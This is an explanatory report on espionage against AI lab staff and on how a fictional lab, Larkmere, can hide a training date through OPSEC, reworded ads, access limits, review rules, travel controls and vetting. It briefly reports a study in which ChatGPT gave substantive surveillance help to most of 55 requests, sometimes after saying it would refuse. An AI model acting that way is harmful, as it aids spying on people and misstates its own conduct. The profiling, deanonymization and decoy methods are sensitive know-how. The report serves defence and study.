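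OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes emails sent to some of the company's employees in the same month by someone posing as a ChatGPT user with a problem. The emails went to both work and personal accounts. OpenAI's defences kept them out of the work inboxes, and the company says the attempts to compromise its employees' accounts failed.

The two companies were almost certainly describing the same campaign, so their reports should be counted as one attack. The month, malware and attackers match, and Proofpoint provided the picture of the email in OpenAI's report. Perhaps the most worrying part for employees is that the attackers targeted personal accounts, which a company's filters don't protect. This suggests that the attackers had linked particular people at OpenAI to their personal addresses, although OpenAI did not explain how.

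OpenAI called the attackers a suspected China-based group. Proofpoint was more cautious, saying it had found signs that they worked in Chinese but could not say with high confidence which state aim they served. It thought they probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI, partly because they were interested in reaching "technical personnel". It also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May about American plans to restrict Chinese access to the technology. This timing is weak evidence of a motive, because Proofpoint lists some of the attackers' files as first observed that same day, which would have left them only hours to react to the news unless they already knew of the plans.

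A newer campaign used a lab's name to attack people outside it. RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* ("Spies in the guise of Anthropic") reports Proofpoint's 2026 findings about emails to American think tanks, law firms and universities. Most targets worked on AI regulation or limits on technology exports. In February the attackers created a fake account in the name of a senior Anthropic manager, asked a think-tank analyst for feedback on the military use of Claude, and then tried to steal the analyst's login details. In other emails they posed as a former White House technology official and invited lawyers to join a nonexistent advisory committee.

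Proofpoint found no confirmed break-in but warned that the campaign might be larger than it could see. It attributed the emails to a group backed by the Chinese government because the targets fitted Beijing's strategic interests. China routinely denies such accusations, and attribution based on interests can be wrong, since other governments would also like to know what American export experts are thinking. Labs can do only so much to prevent such attacks. Anthropic can train its own staff and filter their email, but these messages went to people who worked elsewhere, and a manager's public name and position made them believable.

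### Approaches through professional networks

Intelligence services also use public profiles to find people they might pay. According to *Covert Connections*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, the United States first publicly accused China of recruiting Americans through LinkedIn in 2018. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued what they called an unprecedented joint warning about the practice. Bloomberg Government's *US, ‘Five Eyes’ Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (2026) quotes them as saying that Chinese military intelligence looks for government and military personnel and for anyone else with access to "classified or privileged information". Many employees of frontier labs have such access.

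The recruiters start with an ordinary-looking offer of work and ask for more sensitive information as trust grows. They pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars for a report, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Spies Using LinkedIn, Job Sites to Recruit Western Workers*. That is not much money for a well-paid AI researcher, but the first payments may matter more because they create a habit, or because they give the recruiter a hold over someone who has broken a confidentiality agreement.

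A week after the warning, American authorities announced they had seized 13 websites of supposed consulting firms. They allege that Chinese intelligence used the sites from November 2023 to recruit current and former officials with security clearances. The people behind the sites used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, but they were not always careful. IBTimes UK's *FBI Reveals China's Exploitation of Trump's Federal Layoffs* reports that one site carried testimonials from characters in the comedy *Anchorman*. In a separate document, the US Navy's criminal investigators warned that foreign operatives had instructions to look for federal employees who publicly showed they were open to job offers.

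A spy who posts a false job advertisement doesn't need to search for traces, because applicants send him their CVs, which often contain more than they would post online. In Cybersecurity Dive, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says that even a government employee's CV may give China valuable unclassified information about how the government works. A lab employee who lists projects, tools and team size to impress a new employer presumably gives away similar information about the lab.

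The seized sites were for recruiting officials, so they show that the method exists but not that anyone has used it on AI researchers. The labs take the possibility seriously. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* opens with a scenario from OpenAI's staff training, in which a stranger befriends an employee at a playground and turns out to be a spy. A reader who stops after the first lines could easily mistake it for a real case.

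In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee under a recording law, alleging that he tried to record conversations through a device hidden in a conference room. They have not accused him of stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign state, and his lawyer says the allegations are wholly out of character. Even if the allegations are true, the case would reveal little about staff traces, because an employee can learn at the office who works on what. A consultant told a newspaper that catching one person means there are half a dozen others. His firm sells threat assessments, and he offered no count to support this.

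### What language models change

Profiling a lab's staff takes a lot of tedious reading. Suppose a person needs two hours to work out from public sources what one employee does, what interests him and whom he trusts. Profiling all 1,000 employees at Larkmere would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, so an attacker would have to choose a few. If a language model did the reading and a person spent five minutes checking each result, profiling everyone would take about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks. It may well then be worthwhile to profile junior employees, whom an attacker would otherwise have skipped.

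OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT users whose behaviour suggested they were working for Chinese intelligence. Their targets included Taiwan's chip industry and American universities and think tanks. They used ChatGPT mainly to fix their own software and to write polite, fluent phishing emails in several languages, though they left implausible contact details in the signature blocks. They also explored whether another model, DeepSeek, could help them read web pages, list targets and produce content likely to interest each one. OpenAI could not confirm that they went ahead with this. It concluded that ChatGPT had made them somewhat more efficient but had given them no new abilities.

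The attackers who emailed OpenAI's staff in 2024 had used ChatGPT in a similar way. OpenAI found that they had asked it for different versions of a job recruitment message and for topics that would interest government employees. OpenAI again concluded that they could have got this help elsewhere. It has an interest in that conclusion because ChatGPT is its product, but the fact that none of the emails reached a work inbox is at least consistent with it.

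Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested how readily a public chatbot helps with such work. Between March and May 2026, Hussain entered 55 plainly worded surveillance requests on ChatGPT's ordinary website. They covered seven areas, including profiling, locating or unmasking individuals, writing monitoring software, and planning camera networks. Hussain read every answer and judged that 33 of the 55 (60%) contained substantive help. ChatGPT sometimes said it would not help and then gave the instructions anyway.

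Hussain chose the requests to draw a wide range of answers, so the 60% figure doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT would help a spy. Some of the requests could have been ordinary technical tasks, such as setting up facial recognition across several cameras. The experiment also measured willingness to help, and a willing answer can be wrong. In Al Ameen's test with synthetic firms, the language models often supported their answers with genuine quotations that did not establish them. A profile of a person can likewise reach a false conclusion even when every line is based on a real post.

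Errors matter most when someone tries to identify the person behind a pseudonym. Suppose 50 of a forum's 50,000 pseudonymous accounts belong to Larkmere employees, and a program compares the accounts' posts with what the employees write under their own names. It correctly identifies 40 of the 50, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 49,950 accounts, or about 500. Only 40 of its roughly 540 matches, or 7%, are correct. For 90% of its matches to be correct, the program could wrongly flag only about four accounts, or one in 12,500 of the other accounts. A better model could get closer to this, and so could a search limited to a small forum where many of the employees are known to post.

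How an attacker uses a list of 540 names depends on what he would lose by making a mistake. A spy loses little by sending 500 emails to people who have never heard of Larkmere. A journalist who published the list would seriously harm most of the people on it, and somebody with a grudge against AI companies might turn up at the home of a person who has never worked for one.

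## How can a lab find and reduce what its public record reveals?

A lab can search its own public record for revealing items before a rival does. The standard method is OPSEC, which grew out of Purple Dragon. NIST's definition lists five steps: identify critical information, analyse threats, analyse vulnerabilities, assess risks and apply countermeasures. Suppose Larkmere will start pretraining its fifth model in September and wants to keep the month secret for three months, until 1 December.

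### Five steps for one date

Larkmere starts by writing down the exact fact it wants to protect and the date when protection ends. An entry such as "everything about the next model" would be too vague to show which items need checking. The end date matters because secrecy makes recruiting harder for as long as it lasts. RAND similarly suggests asking how long each of a lab's techniques will stay valuable, since rivals may soon discover it themselves.

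The threat analysis covers who wants the fact, what they can do and what they already know. The main threat is a rival lab, which could make offers to Larkmere's engineers just when Larkmere needs them most. Larkmere's chip supplier probably knows the month already, so Larkmere has to rely on a confidentiality agreement with the supplier.

For the vulnerability analysis, somebody who does not know when the run starts should read the public record as the rival would. Anyone who knows that it starts in September will find signs of September even where there are none, much as Al Ameen's search for evidence behind correct answers mostly turned up false matches. Larkmere hires a consultant who has no access to its plans and asks for the most likely month, a probability and the items behind the estimate. It can also ask a language model, but should run the model on its own computers, because anyone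 who sees the question learns what Larkmere is worried about. Al Ameen built the analyser to run on the owner's laptop for a similar reason.

Risk assessment compares the damage an item could do with what it would take to deal with it. An outsider who knew only the spacing of Larkmere's earlier training runs would put the probability of a September start at 20%. One of Larkmere's job advertisements names the month, which raises the probability to nearly 100% for any reader who believes it. A grid operator's public forecast of higher electricity demand near the data centre is much weaker evidence. If such a forecast is 1.5 times as likely when a run starts in September as when it doesn't, it raises the probability from 20% to 27%. Larkmere's managers decide to accept any probability below a third, so they fix the advertisement and leave the forecast alone.

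After applying the countermeasures, Larkmere repeats the test with a different consultant, since the first has seen the old version. The list of secrets and the items that reveal them would be very useful to a rival, so few people should have a copy.

### Six ways to deal with an item

The consultant's report names six items, and each calls for a different response.

| Item | Choice | What Larkmere does | Cost or remaining risk |
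|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertisement that names September | State it more generally | Describes the work without the month | Some good candidates lose interest |
| Cooling supplier's customer story, planned for August | Delay it | Asks the supplier to publish in December | The supplier may refuse or want something in return |
| Countdown to the run on the careers page | Remove it | Drops it at the next monthly update | Other people may hold copies |
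| Project calendar that anyone with the link can open | Restrict who sees it | Puts it behind a login | The contractors who need it could still leak it |
| Opening of the new data centre | Publish it deliberately | Announces the opening and explains that the site will serve both customers and research | Confirms that Larkmere has more computing power |
| Grid operator's forecast | Accept the risk | Nothing | A careful reader gets to 27% |

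It makes sense for a lab to publish a fact that outsiders will learn anyway. People who live near Larkmere's data centre can see that it has opened. By announcing the opening, Larkmere also gives readers a true and harmless explanation for the extra electricity, which makes the grid forecast weaker evidence of a training run.

Larkmere can edit its own pages at any time, within the limits of disclosure law, but it needs the supplier's agreement to delay the customer story. Larkmere can get that agreement more easily when it signs the purchase contract than in August, when the supplier would infer from a sudden request that the date is sensitive. None of these choices affects what Larkmere must report to regulators.

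### One advertisement, rewritten

Larkmere's original advertisement reads:

> **Senior reliability engineer, Pretraining.** We start training our fifth model in September, on 40,000 chips at our new data centre. You will join a team of six who keep the run going, with night shifts until January. You must be able to start by 15 August. Experience with Corvane cooling systems is essential. Salary: $300,000 to $380,000.

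After the review it reads:

> **Senior reliability engineer, Research Infrastructure.** We train large AI models. You will keep long jobs running on one of the bigger chip clusters in the industry, with night shifts for part of the year. We hire for this role all year and will discuss start dates at interview. Experience with liquid-cooled hardware is essential. The salary is $300,000 to $380,000.

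| Change | What it hides | Cost in recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the fifth model and September | The month and the project | Less appeal to engineers who want to be there when a big run begins |
| Moves the start date to the interview | A deadline that points to the month | Interviews with people who are not free in time |
| Replaces "until January" with "part of the year" | The length of the run | Parents of small children can't judge the job until they ask |
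| Replaces the number of chips with a comparison | The scale of the run | A weaker selling point, since experienced engineers compare numbers |
| Replaces Corvane, the invented supplier, with a type of hardware | Who supplies the cooling | More applicants who need training |
| Changes the team name | The stage of development | Pretraining specialists may overlook the advertisement |

The lab could easily delete "September" from the job ad but overlook the other two dates. Someone who must start by 15 August and work nights until January is probably joining a run that begins in late summer or early autumn. The salary can stay because applicants want to know it and it doesn't indicate the month.

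The extra work is small for one post. If recruiters call 40 applicants and a quarter of them can't start before October, they waste ten calls, or about a day's work. Across 200 posts that would be 200 working days, so Larkmere should do this only for advertisements related to an item on its list.

The new text also has to be true. If Larkmere were hiring only for this run, it would have to drop the sentence saying that it hires all year round. Successful applicants need to know about the start date and the night shifts before they accept, so a few people outside the company will know the month, and some of them will turn the job down and work for a rival. Larkmere can limit this by naming the month only in the final interview. Rewording the advertisement also doesn't hide when it was posted. Ten similar openings in one week of June would still look like preparation for something, so Larkmere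 might spread them over the spring.

### Testing the rewording

Al Ameen directly tested this kind of rewording on the synthetic firms. The secrets were the 188 planted facts that the analyser had found. A program without a language model then changed the passages that contained them. In one version, it replaced each fact with a true but coarser statement. For example, a sentence that named the board of directors as the final authority on big decisions now named the firm's "senior governance" instead. In a second version, the program deleted the sentences, and in a third, it kept them and added neutral, true sentences. The table shows how many of the 188 secrets each reader found.

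| Treatment | Characters changed | Al Ameen's analyser | Gemma 4 | Llama 3.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 188 | 114 | 134 | 126 | 158 |
| Coarser wording | 12,612 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion | 21,111 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Added sentences | 10,252 | 188 | 119 | 147 | 134 | 162 |

Coarser wording hid every secret that the four language models had found in the original record, and it changed 40% fewer characters than deletion. In two cases a model still gave the right answer, but it had missed that secret in the original, so it may have guessed. Two of the 188 secrets needed deletion even in the first version, because of a fault in how the analyser read them. Added sentences hid nothing, and the models did slightly better with them than without, which Al Ameen attributes to ordinary variation between runs.

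Coarser wording also did less damage than deletion to the rest of the record. It changed the analyser's answers to 3 questions unrelated to the secrets, compared with 8 for deletion. The language model queries cost $4.25 in total, so a lab could afford to repeat such a test every time it changes its careers page.

These results are less impressive than they look, because Al Ameen tested what the preprint calls an easy case. He had placed each secret in exactly one passage, or *carrier*, and nothing else in the record supported it, so editing that passage should have been enough to hide it. One secret still partly survived. The program had hidden a firm's hiring capability, but the models could work out roughly what it was from a true, unchanged sentence nearby. The mention of night shifts until January in Larkmere's advertisement would have allowed a similar inference. The 40% also counts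 only characters, which is a poor measure of harm to a lab, since changing three words can make it lose its best applicant and deleting a long paragraph may do no harm.

### Facts with several carriers

Secrets often appear in more than one public source. Larkmere's job advertisement and its supplier's customer story both mention September, and a reader needs to notice only one of them. If a reader has an independent 60% chance of noticing each, they have an 84% chance of noticing at least one. Fixing only the advertisement lowers this to 60%. It would not help against a language model that reads everything and misses nothing, because the model would still find the month in the customer story.

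Al Ameen confirmed this in separate tests on sixteen synthetic people. Each person's record stated each of two facts, the number of their children and their email provider, in two independent places. The analyser found all 32 facts, even after one mention of each was deleted, but found none after both were deleted. Even then, somebody who always guessed the most common answer would have got 22 of the 32 right. Larkmere has the same problem, because an outsider who knows only how its earlier runs were spaced will still give September a 20% chance.

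Some routes to a secret require two items together. Suppose an old blog post mentions that Larkmere tests its chips six weeks before every big run, and a draft notice to customers warns of tests on 20 July. Neither gives the date of the run, but together they point to the end of August. To block every route, Larkmere must change the advertisement, the supplier's story and either the post or the notice. Computer scientists call the smallest set of changes that does this a *minimum hitting set*. Larkmere should change the notice because it is still a draft, whereas other people may have copied the post.

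Some revealing records are hard to find because nobody wrote them as text. Al Ameen found 13 of Apple's vendors in the technical records that the company's internet domains publish automatically, and none of them appeared in Apple's own pages. A lab that checks only its prose could miss a supplier exposed this way.

### Decoys

If a lab can't remove a carrier, it might try adding misleading activity, or *decoys*. Al Ameen tested this on the same synthetic people, with the hours they usually woke up and went to sleep as the secrets. One program estimated these from the most common hours of a person's first and last online activity each day, and got 21 of 32 right. Al Ameen then added about 14 harmless web searches per person, timed to skew the program's estimates, and its score fell to 11. The same number of searches at random times only lowered it to 20.

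With the decoys added, a second program, which used the median hour instead of the most common one, went from 16 right answers to 18. Extra activity that shifts the most common hour can move the median closer to the right answer. Careful deletions also worked less well against the second program, cutting its score only from 16 to 15, while the first program's fell from 21 to 13. An observer who kept a copy of the record from before the decoys could recover the original answers exactly.

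Coarser wording probably worked against every reader because it removed the fact from the record. Decoys and partial deletions leave a pattern and depend on the reader using a particular method to analyse it. Larkmere doesn't know how its rivals analyse its record, so it has little reason to expect decoys to work on them.

### When a removal gives the secret away

Readers may notice when a lab removes something from its public record. In January 2024, The Intercept reported that OpenAI had quietly deleted a ban on using ChatGPT for "military and warfare". The story would have been harder to write if the ban had never existed. Al Ameen cites it to support the view that rewording a policy is itself a disclosure.

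Suppose Larkmere takes down its September advertisement overnight. If a lab does this in 50% of the months in which a run starts and in 5% of other months, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the probability of a September start rises from 20% to 71%. If Larkmere instead refreshes all its advertisements on the first of every month, the disappearance is equally likely whether or not a run starts, and the probability stays at 20%. Switching to coarser wording after publication has the same weakness as a sudden removal, because anyone with the old text can see which words the lab wanted to hide. Al Ameen's test did not cover this case, since its language models had no old copies to compare. Choosing the coarser wording before the advertisement goes out is much safer.

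Economists argue that if outsiders know a firm has news that it could publish truthfully at no cost, they will assume its silence hides bad news, because a firm with good news would have spoken. The argument is weaker when publication is costly or when outsiders can't tell whether there is any news. Larkmere should therefore never comment on when its runs start, even in months when it has nothing to hide. If it denied false rumours and refused to comment on true ones, each refusal would confirm the rumour.

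Al Ameen has turned these concerns into rules. A lab may state a fact more generally or shift its timing. It may remove a fact only if it can explain why readers won't take the gap as a signal. For Larkmere's countdown, the explanation is that the careers page changes every month anyway. The rules require approval for additional signals and forbid false or misleading statements of *material* fact, meaning any fact that could change what an investor, a customer or an applicant decides.

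Advertising the same job with a false January start could easily mislead Larkmere's rivals, but it would also mislead applicants, who would plan their lives around the date, and perhaps investors. Rivals might detect the lie, too. Al Ameen describes a retailer whose sales investors estimated from its sequential order numbers. When the retailer began to skip numbers, observers who counted orders over a set time noticed. If a rival caught Larkmere lying, it would learn that the date mattered enough to lie about, and it would have less reason to believe the true but vague statements on which the other countermeasures depend.

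### What the AI security frameworks cover

The best-known frameworks for AI security deal mainly with theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, so it doesn't address hiding a training date. It can still help a lab decide what to publish about security. RAND accepts that labs hold information they can't responsibly share, but wants policymakers and others to understand how a lab's measures translate into protection. A lab can use the report's five security levels to describe that protection in general terms. Larkmere could announce that it aims to withstand organised cybercriminals, which is level three, without describing the system that stores its weights. Attackers would learn something from this, but less than from an advertisement for an engineer to maintain that system.

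RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, is more relevant to public traces. It defines five matching *insight security levels* for techniques and know-how, and describes techniques partly by how far outsiders can infer them from a system's behaviour or other external signals. Published test results, for instance, may reveal part of a model's design. RAND reports that the experts it consulted saw employees accidentally revealing information in casual conversations and conference presentations as a major risk that technical controls can't solve.

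Measures that affect the public record are scattered across the levels:

- At level two, researchers receive OPSEC training so that they know somebody may be trying to steal their work.
- At level three, each protected area of research gets a codeword that does not describe it.
- At level four, the lab reviews papers, blog posts and online profiles that might touch on sensitive techniques.

Level four is meant to stop most ordinary operations by leading state agencies, and it includes expensive measures such as rooms shielded against radio signals. RAND does not intend the levels as a checklist, so a lab has no reason to wait until it can afford those measures before reviewing its own blog posts. Codewords help less once employees put them on their profiles, as the intelligence workers in ICWatch's collection did.

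Level four also includes deliberate misinformation. The lab gives different people slightly altered versions of a secret document, so that if one version turns up outside, the lab can trace the leak. These versions are for use inside the lab and mislead outsiders only if somebody leaks them, so they need not conflict with the ban on false statements.

RAND's list of 44 attack vectors does not include reading public information, although RAND asked people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier labs, whether any vectors were missing. Neither the list nor the measures that the report adds for techniques mention job advertisements. This is partly because RAND defines an attack vector as a way to acquire a technique without authorisation, and nobody needs authorisation to read an advertisement. Public traces still make several of the listed attacks easier, such as phishing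 and bribery.

RAND's report treats vendors mainly as a route for attackers, who could compromise a cloud provider, a chat service or a contractor that holds a lab's data, or set up a front company to pose as a supplier. It does not discuss honest suppliers that hold no secrets but publish stories about new customers. A security team could therefore follow the whole framework while recruiters and suppliers kept publishing Larkmere's September date. To prevent this, the lab would have to assign someone to check sensitive job advertisements before they appear, and its supplier contracts would have to give it the right to approve customer stories.

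## Which rules on staff posts, access and travel help, and what do they cost?

A lab can reword its own advertisements, but it can influence the posts and profiles its employees write only through rules about what staff may know, say and take abroad. These rules differ in which traces they reduce and whom they burden.

| Measure | What it can reduce | Who carries most of the burden |
|---|---|---|
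| Need-to-know access | Remarks and posts by people who know the secret | Researchers who need ideas from other teams |
| Review of talks and posts | Dates and project details in slides, papers and interviews | Speakers and reviewers |
| Training on profiles | Revealing job titles and careless replies to strangers | All staff, a little |
| Removal of personal data | Home addresses and phone numbers held by data brokers | The lab, which pays for it |
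| Travel briefings and clean devices | Posts that show where someone is, and files on a lost or copied laptop | Staff who travel often |
| Risk-based vetting | No trace directly, since it is aimed at people who might misuse their access | Foreign-born staff and people who can copy the weights |

### Fewer people who know

Need-to-know access, or compartmentalisation, protects a date more directly than any other measure, because employees cannot reveal a date they do not know. Suppose 400 people at Larkmere know that pretraining starts in September, and each has a 1% chance of revealing the month beforehand. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one person reveals it is 98%. If only 40 people know, the probability is 33%.

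Larkmere may struggle to get down to 40, because night-shift engineers, chip buyers and the people who run the building all have to plan around September. The rule also limits only what people can say, so testers who have never heard the launch date will still post less if testing keeps them busy.

Much of the evidence for need-to-know access comes from places that lacked it. In the Reuters article on OpenAI's security lapses, carried by The Indian Express, five people said that anyone at OpenAI with access to the company's code could also see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. In 2023 an outsider broke in and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said he had reached only chat channels open to the whole company. That is reassuring about the rest of its systems, but it also means that narrower channels would have exposed less. OpenAI says it now restricts access to sensitive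 work and keeps much of its most sensitive code separately.

Internal AI tools make wide access to documents riskier. According to a court filing, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device had used one to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. *Help wanted*, in The Straits Times, reports that he pleaded not guilty on 6 November. Whatever the court decides, a tool that searches every document an employee may open can reveal sensitive information unless permissions restrict access to it. Executives' itineraries therefore need the same protection as training dates.

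Labs also separate people physically. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with tented spaces and turnstiles. At Meta, other employees cannot enter the building where the Superintelligence Lab works, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Walls stop people from overhearing things, but colleagues can still see who goes in, which marks those people as worth approaching.

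The main drawback of these rules is the engineering time they take. One of Reuters' sources said that in August an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, though access rules were presumably only part of that work. When projects are kept separate, researchers may also spend months on an idea without knowing that another team has already tried it. Safety staff can't object to a project they don't know about, so a lab should decide early which of them will have access.

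### Review, and the Grok 3 post

A conference talk has slides and a date, so somebody can check it in advance. If Larkmere's 400 researchers each submit two talks or papers a year, and each takes an hour to review, reviewing them all takes less than half of one person's working year. Reviewing everyday posts, at five per researcher per week and three minutes each, would take 100 hours a week, and researchers would probably stop posting or post without asking. Interviews are hard to review because people improvise, as the xAI podcast showed.

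A lab that can't review everything has to tell its staff what to keep quiet about, and it can easily get this wrong. In February 2025 an xAI engineer posted his personal ranking of AI models for writing code. He put the unreleased Grok 3 below several OpenAI models and marked it "expected, tbd" (to be determined). By his account, quoted by Windows Central, xAI told him to delete the post or be fired, because he had acknowledged that Grok 3 existed. He refused to delete it and resigned.

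Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had announced the model on the same platform more than a month earlier, according to Al-Sibai's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Just Sacked an Engineer for Posting*. Despite the headline, the engineer resigned under threat of dismissal. Musk's only reported response was "That's weird". The only public account of xAI's demands comes from the engineer, who had reason to present them unfavourably.

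If his account is right, the demand protected hardly anything. Anyone interested in xAI already knew that Grok 3 existed, so they learned nothing from the name. The ranking was more sensitive, because readers may assume that an employee has seen test results. Both the engineer and Al-Sibai suspected that the low ranking had annoyed the company, but the engineer said he did not know how good the model would be. It would have been much easier for xAI to defend a rule against publicly guessing how an unreleased model will perform than a rule against naming one.

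The demand also drew attention to the post, turning a list that most readers would soon have forgotten into a news story about an unreleased model. A rival might have taken the company's nervousness as a sign that the launch was close, and xAI did release the model less than a week after the resignation.

The engineer mentioned that he had worked on a "very cool" feature and declined to describe it, because that really was confidential. He could tell a secret from a public fact without help. Staff who have to treat both alike may start to ignore the rule altogether. Larkmere could write a narrower one:

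> You may repeat anything Larkmere has published. Ask before you post about the date, size or performance of an unreleased model. You will get an answer within one working day. This rule does not limit what you say about pay, working conditions or suspected wrongdoing.

The reviewer should refuse all guesses about dates, including wrong ones. If the reviewer refused only correct guesses, each refusal would confirm a date the employee was not supposed to know.

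### Training and personal data

Official advice for staff is mostly about strangers who approach them. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of MI5, runs a campaign called "Think Before You Link", which teaches people to recognise fake profiles on professional networks, report them and remove them from their contacts. In 2023 the head of MI5 said that suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. That figure does not show how many approaches succeeded, but it explains why the advice is addressed to ordinary employees as well as executives.

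The labs' own training includes similar advice. NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* lists some of what OpenAI reportedly tells employees: use privacy screens on public transport, wipe whiteboards after meetings and watch for eavesdroppers in cafés. Anthropic has almost entirely banned clothing and other items with its logo, according to a *New York Post* report relayed by World Journal's *頂尖AI公司防間諜 要求員工別做「這些事」* ("Top AI companies guard against spies and ask employees not to do 'these things'"). These measures take little effort, but only a few affect what outsiders can read online.

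Training staff may not change their behaviour much. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 hospital employees over eight months. Trained employees fell for the emails almost as often as untrained ones, with a difference of less than two percentage points. Editing a profile is easier than spotting a fake email, because employees have time and nobody is trying to deceive them. A short session in which staff open their profiles and replace "pretraining, fifth model" with "research engineer" might therefore work better than a lecture. Staff looking for a new job will want to keep the detail, and the lab can't do much about that.

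Removing personal data protects people more than it protects secrets, since a home address doesn't help anyone work out when a training run happened. In 2024 Consumer Reports tested seven paid removal services and found that they had deleted only about a third of the entries after four months. Requests that people made on their own removed about 70%. So a lab might do better to give employees an afternoon off and help with the forms than to buy a subscription.

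Californians can also use a state website to send one deletion request to all registered data brokers, who have had to act on such requests since August 2026. The law exempts public records such as property registers. Employees may have to ask their families to send requests too, since a spouse's entry often gives the same address.

### Travel, and China's controls

A *clean device* is a laptop or phone that holds only what a trip requires, and that the lab checks or wipes afterwards. A border officer cannot copy a document that isn't on the device, though the case for clean devices rests more on logic than on trials. They inconvenience frequent travellers most, because those staff repeatedly have to work without their usual files. Clean devices don't remove public traces of the trip itself, but the lab can use a briefing to ask staff to post their conference photographs after they get home,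 which takes almost no effort.

Chinese companies and authorities reportedly go much further. In 2025, insiders said DeepSeek employees who worked on models had to hand in their passports, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. It was unclear how many of about 130 employees this affected, or whether the company or the state had ordered it. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. Some had previously only had to report their plans. The story, carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, relied on unnamed sources, and neither the companies nor the responsible ministry responded. In late September, Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children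 now needed approval too, even for short trips. It was unclear whether this applied to the families of everyone affected, according to Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*.

State Council Order No. 841, in force since 15 September 2026, allows central authorities to stop citizens who have broken rules on technology exports from leaving China if the violation may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), writing for a Chinese law firm, say that the order creates no completely new approval system and that nobody may be barred solely because of their occupation or employer. The order therefore does not confirm the Bloomberg reports of a list of people who need permission because of their importance, whether or not they have broken any rule.

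Chinese officials and their critics disagree about how far the order reaches. In the state-run Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), China's immigration authority said the order would not affect ordinary business, study or tourism. Human Rights Watch objects in *China* (2026) that the terms are vague and that authorities may withhold notice of a ban if giving it could affect national security. The objection is hard to dismiss because, although the conditions are narrow on paper, officials decide whether somebody has met them and need not always explain why. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), points out that outsiders will learn how China uses the power only once there are cases.

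The order also matters for foreign researchers who visit China. Human Rights Watch says one article of the order lets the authorities stop foreigners on certain blacklists from leaving, but Song and Guan say the same article lets the authorities refuse them entry. A lab planning a trip should ask a lawyer which reading is correct.

Travel limits can reveal which researchers matter most. According to The Straits Times, Chinese authorities decide whom to restrict by their importance to the country, not just by seniority, so the list would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The service can guess part of the list from who stays at home. Suppose a government restricts 20 of a lab's 100 senior researchers, and that restricted researchers attend a foreign conference in 10% of years and the others in 60%. A restricted researcher is then about 11 times as likely as an unrestricted one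 to miss three years in a row, and three missed years raise the probability that a researcher is on the list from 20% to 74%. The real figure would be lower, because some unrestricted researchers stay at home every year for other reasons, such as a dislike of flying. But extending the restrictions to families gives observers more cancelled trips to notice.

A milder rule can have the same flaw. Song and Guan recommend that companies apply stricter pre-departure checks to core technical staff than to people on routine business. This saves money, but if only the people who can copy the weights carry a special laptop, an observer can use it to identify them. Larkmere could avoid this by giving every traveller the same laptop.

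The Chinese limits may also drive away the people they are meant to keep. The Straits Times notes that engineers with international ambitions may leave earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to restrict. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, as saying that for keeping talent, "carrots are more important than sticks". Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many leaks the limits have prevented, so outsiders can't judge whether the limits have been worth it.

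### Vetting by access

Vetting is meant to stop the wrong people from getting access. At its simplest, it means checking that applicants are who they claim to be. People seeking jobs under false identities have already targeted Anthropic, according to the company's share filing as Constantin quotes it.

Deeper checks are more contentious, especially for foreign employees. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. The company could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended the models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

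Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published the following month, proposes to avoid such blanket bans by grading checks according to the harm an employee could do:

- Most staff would go through only a check of their immigration status and of official lists.
- People who query unreleased models or run tests for dangerous capabilities would also answer questions about regular travel to certain countries, contacts there and financial ties.
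- The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting.

Grading the checks means they harm fewer people by mistake. If a deep check wrongly casts suspicion on 5% of honest employees, checking all 1,000 people at Larkmere would harm about 50 of them, while checking only the 30 who can copy the weights would harm one or two. However, the middle group could become very large, because frontier labs often let ordinary employees work with unreleased models.

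Checks based on access also cover people whom nationality checks miss. The accused OpenAI engineer is a Saudi citizen but a lawful permanent resident of the United States, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. American export rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so checks limited to foreign persons would have missed him.

Even graded checks will burden foreign-born staff more, because they are more likely to have continuing contacts abroad, such as parents in China whom a researcher phones every week. A lab that excluded non-citizens outright would risk breaking anti-discrimination law. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens who were allowed to work.

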